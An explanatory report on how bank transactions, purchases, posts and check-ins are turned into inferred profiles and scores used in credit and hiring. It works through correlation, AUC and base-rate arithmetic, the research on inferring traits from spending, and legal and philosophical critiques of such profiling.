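# Profiling from Transaction and Social Data: How Inferred Profiles Can Misdescribe People and Affect Credit and Employment

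## What transaction and social data are and how they become profiles and scores

Profiling from transaction and social data means inferring what a person is like, or what they will do, from records they left while doing something else. Transaction data are records of purchases, card payments and bank account movements. Social data are what people post, like, list or share on social platforms, including their links to other users and their check-ins, which are records users make on an app to say that they are at a named place. Banks, lenders, advertisers and employers turn such records into inferred profiles, which are descriptions that the people themselves never gave. Often the worst result is a badly aimed advertisement. But a profile can also feed a score, a number that ranks a person by a predicted outcome such as repayment or success in a job, and a lender or employer can then refuse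 that person a loan or an interview.

### What one record contains

Nadia, an invented customer, works shifts in a hospital kitchen and shares a flat. One Friday in March, she leaves these three records.

| Source | The record | Who holds it first |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Debit; 13 March; 64.20; US dollars; "GREENLEAF PHARMACY 0417" | Her bank. The shop holds the list of items |
| Social media post | Her account name; 23:48; "quitting tomorrow, moving to the sea"; 14 likes and the accounts that gave them | The platform, and anyone who can see the post |
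| Check-in | Her account name; "Lucky Star Casino"; type of venue; map position; 19:05 | The company that runs the app |

The card payment has the same fields that Zhao and Cochran (2025) had for each bank transaction in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study from the US non-profit FinRegLab: type, date, amount, currency and a description supplied by the bank. The bank therefore knows the total and the payee. Only the pharmacy can look up whether Nadia bought medicine, shampoo or a birthday card, and even the pharmacy doesn't know whom it was for. The recipient can change what a purchase implies about the buyer. In *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) had a language model interpret Amazon purchases. The model read an item from a baby registry as a sign that a friend or relative of the buyer had recently had a child, whereas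 a cruder system would have marked the buyer as a parent.

The post does not show that Nadia was joking with a colleague after a bad shift. The check-in does not show that she was at the casino for a cousin's birthday dinner in its restaurant. Both also depend on what Nadia chooses to make public, and people rarely post about routine activities such as going to the supermarket.

### From records to a decision

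Nadia applies online for a $2,000 loan, and the lender asks for permission to read her bank account. A data aggregator, a company that connects to banks on customers' behalf, copies her transaction history and sorts it. The aggregator in Zhao and Cochran's study put every transaction into one of 64 categories, such as salary, rent or loan payment.

The lender, or a scoring company working for it, then reduces the records to features, which are numbers that each summarise many transactions. Few customers see this step. Many features are proxies, which stand in for something the records don't show directly. Zhao and Cochran used median monthly inflow as a proxy for income, the number of large purchases as a proxy for affluence, and the number of days with a negative balance as a sign of financial stress. They produced 1,976 features per person.

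Each feature depends on a rule, and a sensible rule can misdescribe a person's finances even when every transaction is recorded correctly. Zhao and Cochran treated payments above $50 as recurring if they came weekly, fortnightly or monthly, with at least three similar ones in three months. One version of the rule matched payments by amount alone. Nadia's flatmate sends her $600 on the first of each month, and Nadia pays the landlord for both of them, so that version would count the flatmate's half of the rent as regular income. Zhao and Cochran also removed transfers between a person's own accounts by looking for an equal debit and credit within three days of each other. But Nadia's savings are at a second bank, which she never linked, so the $150 she saves each month has no matching credit and looks like spending.

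A data seller or bank can also use the same records to place people in a segment, a named group that it believes shares an attribute. Mitsuhashi and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for a major Japanese bank. Having a language model read the history of each of tens of millions of customers would cost too much, so the model instead reads about 50,000 common patterns, each made up of a payee's name and the direction of the money. For each pattern, it writes short descriptions and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each is likely to apply. The direction matters because paying a music school suggests a pupil or a parent, while receiving money from one suggests a teacher.

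Everyone who matches a pattern gets the same descriptions. For payments to one firm that offers housekeeping, babysitting and elder care, the model gave its highest score, about 0.45, to a busy parent in a two-income household, and about 0.25 to a person caring for an elderly relative. If Nadia pays such a firm to look in on her grandmother, the bank's database will score her higher as a parent than as a carer. The bank uses the system for marketing and audience analysis, where a wrong guess does little harm, and the developers do not present the scores as calibrated probabilities.

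Nadia's check-in may also reach a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people it has no direct dealings with. A broker that obtained the app's records could list her under casino visitors, and she would probably not know the broker exists. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) names data brokers, phone permissions and social media accounts as possible sources of non-financial data that lenders might use. Under US law, some of what data brokers sell counts as a consumer report, which brings legal duties.

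The lender's model, fitted to past borrowers, turns Nadia's features into a score. Zhao and Cochran's models estimated the chance that a person would default on a new account within 12 months, where default meant falling at least 90 days behind, a write-off, a repossession, a foreclosure or a bankruptcy. They simulated lenders with cut-offs at 3%, typical of those who serve the safest borrowers, at 5%, and at 7%, which is closer to subprime lending. If Nadia's estimated chance of default is 4%, the lender with the 3% cut-off would refuse her, while the one with the 5% cut-off would give her the loan, probably at a higher price.

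An employer can go from a social media post to a judgment about an applicant in a minute. A manager searches for Nadia's name, reads the post about quitting, concludes that she is unreliable and opens the next application. The manager creates no features or scores, and quite possibly keeps no record of the reason.

### Descriptions, forecasts and decisions

People often confuse descriptions, forecasts and decisions, which need different evidence. "Nadia is impulsive" is a description, "Nadia will miss a payment" is a forecast, and "Lower Nadia's credit limit" is a decision. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), partly separates these when it lists grouping similar customers and assessing creditworthiness as different uses of AI in banks.

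A researcher can check a description by asking Nadia or giving her a questionnaire. A lender can check a forecast only by waiting and comparing the outcomes of many people with similar scores. Nadia's outcome alone is weak evidence, because a 4% risk of default is consistent with her paying or defaulting. The lender's decision depends on the forecast and on its cut-off, prices and willingness to accept losses, so the decision can't be true or false, and two lenders with the same 4% forecast can reach opposite decisions.

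A forecast can also be accurate when the description behind it is false. Casino check-ins might correlate with missed payments across a million users, and that link could improve a model's forecasts even though Nadia has never placed a bet. The Federal Reserve article warns that complex models built on non-financial data may contain variables that track repayment mathematically but have no obvious connection to creditworthiness. An accurate description can also lead to a wrong forecast, since Nadia may be impulsive and still pay every bill on time.

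Forecasts are also hard to check for people who are rejected. If the lender turns Nadia down, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. Zhao and Cochran could study only people who had opened a new account, and they acknowledge that this introduces bias. They think the bias is smaller in their data than in a single lender's, because someone rejected by one lender may have borrowed from another.

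### Correlation and AUC

Research on profiles often reports a correlation, written *r*, which is how closely two measures move together across a group. It runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), with a minus sign when one measure falls as the other rises. Suppose five people order takeaway one, two, three, four and five times a month, and a questionnaire ranks them for impulsiveness, with 5 the most impulsive. If their ranks, in that order, are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, then *r* is 0.8, and the number of orders is a decent guide to how impulsive each person is. If the ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, then *r* is 0.3. People who order more still tend to be more impulsive, but the most impulsive of the five orders only three times a month, and the one who orders four times is the second least impulsive.

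AUC (short for "area under the curve") is used for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gave five past borrowers default risks of 9%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 2%, and the borrowers at 9% and 4% later defaulted. Pairing each defaulter with each of the three who repaid makes six pairs. The defaulter has the higher risk in every pair except the one that matches the 4% defaulter with the 6% repayer, so the AUC is five sixths, or 0.83.

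How well a model can infer facts about people from transaction data depends heavily on the question. Mitsuhashi and colleagues had a language model read people's Amazon histories and guess their answers to a survey. The AUC was 0.82 for having become pregnant and 0.50, no better than chance, for having lost a job.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. If the model had predicted twice the risk for all five borrowers, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a lender with a 5% cut-off would refuse four of them instead of two. AUC also doesn't account for how rare the outcome is, which greatly affects how many of the people a model flags are flagged correctly.

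### Thin files and alternative data

Lenders already have a standard source, the credit file, which lists a person's loans and cards, what they owe and whether they paid on time. But people must have borrowed to have one. According to the Federal Reserve article, FICO, the pioneer of credit scoring, needs at least one account that is six months old and one with a report in the past six months. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) recounts that Anita Chalkley, now an executive at the card issuer Synchrony, moved to the United States from Australia 16 years ago with no US credit history and struggled even to rent an apartment or get the utilities connected.

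A thin file is a credit record with too little information for a reliable score, and the number of people who have one depends on the definition. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimate that 87.5% of US adults had a score in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record but no score, because the record was out of date or held too few accounts, and 2.7%, about 7 million people, had no record. The Federal Reserve applies "thin file" to the 9.8%, about 25 million people. Zhao and Cochran apply it to anyone with two or fewer credit accounts, scored or not, and cite an Equifax estimate of 62 million. An older estimate that 26 million adults had no record in 2010 still circulates, but Kambara and Luce reduced it to 13.5 million because the original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in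 collection or closed accounts.

Alternative data are data used in lending that are not in a traditional credit report. They range from rent payments and bank balances to a person's field of study, type of phone and social media posts. Lenders want them partly to find good borrowers they would miss by relying on credit files, and partly to identify risky borrowers who have decent scores. Mortgage lenders have long read bank statements by hand, but on a consumer loan of $1,000 or less the lender's entire revenue may be under $30, too little to pay for much manual review. Software made it affordable to decide on small loans from the income, spending and balances in a bank account, a practice called cash-flow underwriting.

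US regulators have treated financial and non-financial alternative data differently. In a 2019 statement, they said that data on income and expenses may carry less risk than other alternative data. The Federal Reserve article makes the case for financial data by matching parts of a credit score to bank account records. Overdrafts correspond to late payments, and the age of the account corresponds to the length of the credit history. The article also notes that many of the newer models have not yet been through a full business cycle.

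### How common the practice is

Lenders' use of such data is growing quickly, though nobody has measured the starting level well. Mastercard's *Expanding access to credit through smarter insights* (2026) reports a March 2026 Harris Poll of 2,940 lenders in 13 markets. Of these lenders, 76% said their use of alternative data had increased over the past five years, and 87% planned to add more within two years. Mastercard sells this kind of data, and the 76% would include a lender that went from using none to running one pilot project. In the same poll, 89% still used at least one traditional source for consumer loans, so the new data mostly supplement the credit file.

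Zhao and Cochran found that large banks and fintech firms have led adoption. Synchrony now uses cash-flow data with customers' consent. PYMNTS's *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (2026) reports that the lender Personify collects bank data from more than 90% of its applicants. In September 2026 the instalment lender Affirm began using a model that approves some people with no FICO score, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). PYMNTS's *Equifax Equips Lenders With Mastercard Open Finance Insights* (2026) reports that since October 2026 Equifax has also offered lenders bank-account insights through Mastercard alongside its own credit file, with the consumer's permission. Still, when Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026) reprinted the Federal Reserve article that month, its editors wrote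 only that many lenders were "exploring" such data. These examples nearly all concern bank records, so they are not evidence that lenders commonly use posts or check-ins.

Estimates of how many employers check candidates' social media vary widely with the question asked. In 2014, only 5% of more than 1,400 organisations told the screening firm SterlingBackcheck that they used social media in background checks, according to *Despite Legal Risks, Companies Still Use Social Media to Screen Employees* from SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals. A year later, SHRM's own survey, which also asked about online searches, put the figure at 43%. The job site CareerBuilder put it at 70% in 2018, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Employers Using Social Media More and More to Screen Candidates* (2018). A 2023 Resume Builder survey, covered in Allwork.Space's *Be Careful What You Post Online*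 (2023), also found that about seven in ten hiring managers checked candidates' social media, and that 85% of those who did had passed over someone because of what they saw.

Some of that spread is probably growth, but much of it likely reflects the difference between formal background checks and managers looking candidates up online themselves. In the undated *Social Media Candidate Screening Survey Report* from Bchex, a background-check vendor, 70% reported informal reviews outside any company process. Bchex has an interest in that number and gives no sample size, but the figure fits this explanation. Employers have also begun to use AI tools to screen social media. *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, advises them to write down specific, job-related reasons for looking and to avoid vague ones such as "culture fit".

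## Why a profile that is right on average can be wrong about a person

Correlations and AUCs describe how well a profile works across a group, but Nadia would want to know how likely it is to be right about her. That probability is often surprisingly low, partly because of arithmetic and partly because of what the records leave out.

### From a correlation to a hit rate

Suppose a bank uses spending to score its customers for materialism, and a questionnaire then measures the trait directly. The simplest thing the bank can infer about Nadia is whether she is above or below the median customer. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the bank puts her on the correct side is

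1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation between the score and the questionnaire, and arcsin(*r*) is the angle whose sine is *r*.

The formula comes from splitting the trait into a part that the score captures and a remainder unrelated to the score. On a chart with the score on the horizontal axis, the remainder on the vertical axis and the average customer in the centre, the customers form a cloud of points that looks the same in every direction. The share of customers inside any wedge from the centre is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. A vertical line through the centre separates high scores from low ones, and a second line through the centre separates people above the median for the trait from those below it. If *r* is 0, the second line is horizontal, and the score is right in two of the four equal quarters, or half the time. As *r* rises, the second line tilts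 by arcsin(*r*), and the two wedges where the score is right each widen by that angle.

*Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, by Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, reported that predictions from bank records correlated with people's measured scores at *r* = 0.15 for broad personality traits and *r* = 0.33 for materialism. If predicted and measured scores are jointly normal, a bank using these predictions to judge whether a customer is above or below average would be right about 55% of the time for the broad traits and 61% for materialism. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

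A 61% hit rate can still be worth money. If the bank picks out 10,000 customers as above the median, about 6,070 of them are, compared with 5,000 in a random list. A luxury retailer that advertises to them reaches 21% more of the people it wants, and the other 3,930 see an advertisement that doesn't interest them. The bank can also be right more often by using only extreme scores. At *r* = 0.33, a customer whose score is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of customers, has a 76% chance of being above the median, but at *r* = 0.15 the same score gives only a 62% chance.

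The same formula also gives the chance that two people picked at random come in the same order on both measures. Dunlap introduced this version in 1994, and Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe it. A manager who used the 0.33 score to choose the less materialistic of two applicants would pick the wrong one about four times in ten.

### When the attribute is rare

Half of all customers are above the median by definition, but many of the attributes data sellers look for are much less common. Suppose 40 of a shop's 1,000 customers are pregnant, a base rate of 4%. The shop's model identifies 70% of the pregnant customers and correctly classifies 72% of the rest as not pregnant.

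| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 28 | 269 | 297 |
| Model clears | 12 | 691 | 703 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 28 of the 297 flagged customers are pregnant, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the attribute, is about 9%. Readers can easily confuse this with the 70% of pregnant customers the model catches, and conclude that a flagged customer is 70% likely to be pregnant. The 269 false alarms come from a fairly small error rate applied to a very large group.

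This model is decent. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, its AUC is about 0.78, not far below the 0.82 that Mitsuhashi and colleagues got for pregnancy from Amazon histories. A flagged customer is more than twice as likely to be pregnant as a random one, which could easily pay for a mailing of coupons. But an employer who treated the flag as fact would be wrong about nine in ten of the people flagged. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the model's usefulness. The model is right about 719 customers out of 1,000, while assuming nobody was pregnant would be right for 960.

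If a maternity clothes shop uses the same model and 400 of its 1,000 customers are pregnant, the model flags 448 people, of whom 280 (63%) are pregnant. The error rates haven't changed, so a seller who quotes only those rates hasn't told the buyer enough to work out what share of flagged customers will be pregnant.

### How correct records mislead

Some errors arise before any model runs. FIDIS's *D7.2*, an inventory of profiling practices from a European research network on identity, warns against confusing data with the facts they represent. A record can be correct in every field and still misrepresent the person.

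One reason, as with the gift from the baby registry, is that the buyer may not be the user. Someone who never drinks buys a case of wine for a colleague's retirement, and the card record shows a wine buyer. If a couple share a card, his fishing tackle and her running shoes look like the purchases of one sporty customer. The same problem arises when a teenager buys games on a parent's account. Mistaken identity is a bigger error, because the record belongs to someone else. If a father and son with the same name live at one address, a data broker that matches people on name and address may give the father the son's debts.

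Merchant names are often ambiguous too. Like Nadia's pharmacy payment, a supermarket payment doesn't show what was bought, and a PayPal payment may show little beyond the method of payment. Amazon and PayPal were among the four most common merchant names in the data that Gladstone and colleagues used. Transactions with unidentified merchants had the label "no merchant tag".

Cash purchases leave even less of a record. If a man withdraws $300 every Friday and buys his food at a street market, his bank account shows almost no spending on food. If he doesn't deposit his restaurant tips, a lender relying on that account would also underestimate his income.

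Records also go out of date. A woman who sold her car last year may still be in a segment of motorists, and people who have given up smoking can remain listed as smokers for years. A model can also give too much weight to the recent past. Suppose that after a burst pipe, a careful saver spends three weeks in a hotel, lives on takeaway and goes overdrawn for the first time. A model based on the past month would classify the saver as impulsive and short of money.

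Many of these errors matter less in a large group. If one wine purchase in ten is a gift, wine buyers as a group still drink more wine than other people, and a model fitted to a million customers will find the link. The measured link will be weaker than the true one, but still useful to a wine merchant. Missing cash transactions are different because they distort the profiles of everyone who lives mainly on cash, always in the same direction. Adding data from other customers also can't show whether a particular case of wine was a gift.

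### From the group to its members

In FIDIS's inventory, the philosopher Anton Vedder distinguishes two kinds of group profile. In a distributive profile, every member of the group has the property described, as in a bank's list of customers who are overdrawn today. A non-distributive profile gives an average or a probability for the group, which may not describe a given member. Custers (2018), in *Data Mining and Profiling in Big Data*, gives the example of a postal area where people have a higher than average chance of asthma, though many of them do not have it.

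Suppose ten customers visit a casino, and one gambles $500 while the other nine only eat in the restaurant. The group's average is $50 of gambling each, though nobody in it gambled $50. In *D7.2*, Hildebrandt writes that a group profile describes an abstract person and need not apply to any real one. Most group profiles, she writes, are non-distributive, meaning that they do not apply to every member of the group, and problems arise when the people who use them forget that. Vedder gives the example of an insurer that refuses an applicant life cover because of the health risks of a postcode, although the applicant is a clear exception. American Express did something similar when it told a customer, in a letter about a cut to his credit limit, that other people who shopped where he did had repaid badly.

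This distinction is hard to apply to probabilities. Vedder calls a profile distributive if every member of the group has a 30% chance of dying before 30, and non-distributive if 30% is only the average. But in both cases about 30 people in 100 die before that age, so an insurer can't work out from the death count which kind of group it has. Likewise, if 4% of the people with Nadia's score default, each of them may have carried a 4% risk, or four in every hundred may have been almost certain to default and the rest almost certain to pay. The lender can look for further data that would split the group. Until it finds some, it knows the default rate among people with her score, but not whether Nadia's own risk is 4%.

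Vedder objects that such profiles judge people by their group rather than on their own merits. He is right about the insurer who ignored evidence that the applicant was an exception. But his objection fails against generalising as a whole, because judging people on their merits also requires generalisations. A lender who approves Nadia because she has never missed a payment is relying on the fact that people who haven't missed payments usually keep paying. Some philosophers conclude that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information about them, including statistics. On that view, the insurer's mistake was to consider only the postcode. Avoiding that mistake, though, would require the insurer to collect more data about everybody.

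Vedder also noted that ordinary privacy rules barely apply to non-distributive profiles, because the information concerns the group and can't be traced to one person. Members may not know that the group exists, since often only the people who defined it can identify it. A company can hide a sensitive profile behind a trivial one, for instance by selling a list of people who buy a certain biscuit when most of them are diabetic.

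### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European data protection law gives people some control over the data companies collect about them but very little over the conclusions companies draw. They propose a right covering "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. Germany once had a similar rule for credit scoring, which required scientifically sound methods and relevant data and barred predictions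 that relied only on a person's address.

Having to answer such questions would prevent much of what goes wrong in the examples above. A company that wanted to base decisions on the pregnancy flag would have to admit that nine in ten flags are wrong. A lender would have to explain why a customer's choice of shops is relevant to repayment, and a correlation might not be enough.

The proposal helps much less when a good score misjudges someone. A score can pass all three tests and still be wrong about Nadia, because the lender's evidence of reliability is about groups. The score is also hard to challenge. Wachter and Mittelstadt contrast the inference that Jessie is a homeowner, which documents can confirm or refute, with the inference that Jade will default on a loan in the next five years, which she can't disprove today. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred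 Personal Data*, call this the verifiability problem. Jade could still point out that the lender has counted a flatmate's rent as her income, and correcting such errors may be the right's main practical use. But Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the lender may consider her objection and keep its decision, because they want to preserve companies' freedom to make their own judgments.

Häuselmann and Custers think how reliable a prediction must be should depend on what the data are for, and they would accept a much weaker prediction from a film recommender than from a lender or an employer. That seems right, and it means no single correlation or AUC could serve as the legal threshold.

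### The critique of predictive optimization

Some critics think better justification can't make these systems acceptable. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight closely, including the lender Upstart and the hiring platform HireVue. They concluded that all seven of their objections apply to all eight.

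Several of the objections are about how predictions can lead to bad decisions. If a lender charges Nadia more because she looks risky, the loan becomes harder to repay, so the forecast can help cause the default. Standard models don't account for this. Models also predict things a company can measure, which may be poor substitutes for what it wants. Employers want people who do the job well, but hiring models may predict a salesperson's sales or whether a flight attendant stays for a year, and neither shows whether they help their colleagues.

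Models can also be inaccurate because their training data leave people out. Upstart, like any lender, has default data only on loans it made, and HireVue trains on people whom companies have already hired. Base rates also differ between places. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for decisions about detention before trial, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so courts there detain too many people. Performance can also fall after launch. The health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, but a later study found 0.63.

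The other three objections are that no scoring system can satisfy every statistical definition of fairness when groups have different base rates, that proper appeals would use up the savings from automation, and that people learn to game the measure. For example, borrowers open store cards to raise their credit scores without becoming any better at repaying.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to show that a system is harmless before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they dropped that phrase and wrote that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". The case against lending systems is weaker than the total suggests, because six of their seven ratings for Upstart rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes from similar systems elsewhere. They plausibly attribute many such ratings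 to companies' secrecy, but we still don't know what an audit would find.

### The lender's reply

A lender can answer that it never claimed to know what Nadia will do. Suppose it earns $100 on each $2,000 loan that a customer repays and loses $1,500 on each default. If it lends to 1,000 people with a 4% risk of default, about 40 default, and it makes $36,000. If it lends to 1,000 people with a 7% risk, about 70 default, and it loses $12,000. So the score is useful to the lender if it separates the two groups, even though it can't identify who will default in either. The lender breaks even at a risk of 6.25%, so it would refuse everyone in the second group, although about 930 of them would have repaid.

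This is a good argument about the lender's finances, as long as defaults are independent of each other. With 1,000 borrowers who each have a 4% risk of default, chance alone would rarely take the number of defaults outside the range of 28 to 52. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the errors no longer cancel out. As Wang and colleagues note, Upstart acknowledges that its models may not predict accurately in bad economic conditions.

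The argument doesn't help the 930 good payers, because each of them gets only one decision, while the lender can spread its mistakes over thousands of loans. The harm from a refusal depends on whether the applicant can borrow elsewhere. Wang and colleagues agree that private companies have more latitude than governments, and that decisions need less justification when people have other options. Applicants have fewer options if every lender buys the same score.

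The lender's second point is that every alternative also makes mistakes. A rule such as "no credit file, no loan" is easy to explain, but it turns away every reliable payer who has recently arrived in the country. Human judgment is expensive, inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. Wang and colleagues concede most of this, and their objections to scoring would be stronger if they had compared its error rate with a loan officer's on the same applicants. They cite one comparison from criminal justice, in which people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. A simple model with two inputs also did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. FICO also found that more complex models improved its scores only slightly, and kept simpler ones that it could explain.

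The lender's reply probably works best for credit. Repayment is recorded, it is close to what the lender cares about, and lenders see results on thousands of loans within a year or two. But it is hard to compare the score with human judgment for people whom both the score and the loan officer would refuse. The reply is also weaker for people with little credit history, whose scores are noisier. A prediction alone can't settle what to offer someone, because the price and terms of the loan affect repayment. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for evaluating such systems as interventions, which for a lender would mean testing different terms on similar borrowers.

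The reply fits hiring less well. A call centre that recruits 500 people a year has something like a portfolio, but a café that needs one cook does not, and neither has a measure of good work as clear as repayment. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery for scarce places, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. Few employers would like the idea, but if a score predicted job performance with a correlation of 0.33, an employer who drew lots between two qualified applicants would choose the better one only about 11 fewer times in every 100 than by following the score.

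## How well purchases and bank records reveal traits and life events

Those calculations assumed a level of accuracy for the profile. To measure accuracy, researchers infer traits or life events from people's spending and compare the results with the same people's questionnaire answers. Purchases reveal gender and a new baby fairly well, but personality only weakly. Shopping records reveal almost nothing about a lost job, though a bank would know at once from seeing the wages stop.

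### Personality from bank records

A 2019 study by Gladstone and colleagues used data from a British money-management app that shows people all their bank accounts in one place. In May 2017, the app's users received a survey by email, with a tablet computer as the prize. The 2,193 participants let the researchers match their answers to a year of their spending, about two million records in all.

The app had already sorted the purchases into 279 categories. For each person, the researchers calculated the share of spending in each category, so spending £500 of £30,000 on books counted the same as spending £50 of £3,000. They also grouped merchants that tended to appear together in people's records into 34 topics, such as one for fast-food chains and one for coffee shops. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no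 questions, such as whether the person spends a lot on eating out, and is fitted to a random part of the data. To test the forest on people whose data had not been used to fit it, the researchers fitted it on nine tenths of the people, predicted the traits of the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times.

The average correlation for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) was 0.15, with openness lowest at 0.12. Materialism had the highest correlation, at 0.33, and self-control was close behind. Most of the links between particular traits and spending are unsurprising. Extraverts spent more of their money on dining and drinking, and materialistic people spent more on jewellery. People with low self-control paid more in bank charges, but so do people whose wages arrive the day after their rent goes out, and the charge looks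 the same in both cases.

On average, spending data predicted the seven traits better than age and gender, which a bank would know anyway. The average correlation was 0.11 for age and gender alone, 0.19 for spending alone, and 0.20 for everything together. However, age and gender predicted agreeableness better than a year of bank records did. The comparison slightly disadvantaged age and gender, because the researchers had to guess gender from first names and couldn't do so for 46% of the people. Predictions were slightly worse for people living in deprived areas, but the effect was weak, and the researchers want others to replicate it before anyone draws strong conclusions.

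The questionnaire was crude, with two questions for each Big Five trait and one for self-control ("I am good at resisting temptation"), so the predictions look less accurate than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, a number up to 1 that measures how consistent the answers to its questions are. For materialism the reliability was 0.62, which raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.33/√0.62, or 0.42. If the questionnaire's errors are pure noise, a bank's guess about whether a customer is above or below the median in materialism would be right about 64% of the time instead of 61%, and for the Big Five traits about 57% instead of 55%.

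Tovanich and Centellegher (2021), in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, tested whether the timing of spending helps predict traits. For 1,306 bank customers, they added features such as how much spending varied and whether it came in bursts. Inferring an individual's traits remained "a challenging task". Materialism and self-control were again predicted best, and among the Big Five only extraversion and neuroticism were predicted reasonably well. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021) used a larger sample of 6,408 people, with 578 features, to work on explaining such predictions.

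Tovanich and Centellegher suggest that the four traits they predicted best could improve advertising, budgeting apps and credit scoring. The credit suggestion is a conjecture, because their study tested how well spending reveals personality, not whether personality predicts repayment. A personality score calculated from bank records also adds no information to those records, so a lender with enough past borrowers could predict repayment directly from the records. The lender would then never have to give materialism as the reason for rejecting a customer.

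### How a language model profiles bank customers

Gladstone and colleagues needed questionnaire answers to train their model to link spending to traits. The pipeline that Mitsuhashi and colleagues built for the Japanese bank needs no such answers because its language model infers what a payment probably implies from general knowledge of the world, so the bank can use it on customers who never filled in a survey. The developers call its three steps Resolve, Profile and Tag.

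Resolve identifies the payee. Payee names reach the bank as abbreviated strings of Japanese characters, so the software matches them to legal company names and, if necessary, searches the web for what the company does. The model turns the result into a plain description, such as a company that provides household services. If a name could belong to several businesses, the pipeline drops it.

The Profile step produces the scored free-text descriptions for each payment pattern. The model also fills in seven fixed attributes, including occupation and whether the person is retired or has children, and can mark any of them "unknown". In the version for shopping data, a pattern can contain several items, because baby formula, nappies and a cot bought around the same time suggest a recent birth much more strongly than any one of them does.

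Thousands of free-text descriptions would be hard to search, so the Tag step groups similar ones and the model names each group. The bank started with about 149 tags, such as "education-investing parent". Marketing staff can search the tags in ordinary language to get a list of customers. Previously, staff read individual customers' transactions and wrote the descriptions by hand, which worked only for a few small audiences.

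After Resolve drops the ambiguous payees, the remaining patterns cover 82.6% of transactions. The developers calculate that more than 99.9% of customers have at least one payment that matches a tagged pattern. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that every customer makes the average number of payments, about five in six months. The low average is more worrying, because a profile based on five payments can be completely changed by one of them, such as Nadia's payment to the firm that looks in on her grandmother.

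Mitsuhashi and colleagues have published the system's coverage and cost at the bank, but not its accuracy there. They measured accuracy on American Amazon purchases, with a different model and a different list of attributes.

### Testing the guesses on Amazon purchases

Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) published the data for that test in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*. They used paid survey sites to recruit 5,027 Americans, who shared their Amazon histories from 2018 to 2022 and answered questions about their income, health and habits. The participants were younger and better educated than the US population, and only 3% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults. The questions on health, smoking and life events covered the whole household, and three quarters of the participants lived with someone else.

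Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran their pipeline on these purchases, then had the language model estimate the probability of ten attributes from each person's tags and labels. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) had used a more traditional method on the same data in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*. They recorded which of 1,619 product categories each person had bought from, trained a classifier on the survey answers of 80% of the people, and tested it on the other 20%.

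| Attribute of someone in the household | AUC, language model (Mitsuhashi and colleagues) | AUC, trained classifier (Berke and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant in 2021 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Had a child in 2021 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Uses a wheelchair | 0.71 | not tested |
| Has diabetes | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Smokes marijuana | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Divorced in 2021 | 0.57 | not tested |
| Drinks alcohol regularly | 0.55 | 0.63 |
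| Smokes cigarettes | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Moved house in 2021 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Lost a job in 2021 | 0.52 | not tested |

The language model averaged 0.61 over the ten attributes when it worked from the tags, the same as when it read people's full purchase histories. So compressing a history into tags loses little on average, but the model's predictions from full histories were already weak. It did well only on attributes that particular products reveal.

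Even the 0.78 for pregnancy overstates how well the method would work for a shop trying to reach customers before they give birth. The survey asked about pregnancies during 2021, but the purchase data run to the end of 2022 and the pipeline ignores dates, so it could recognise a pregnancy from nappies bought after the birth.

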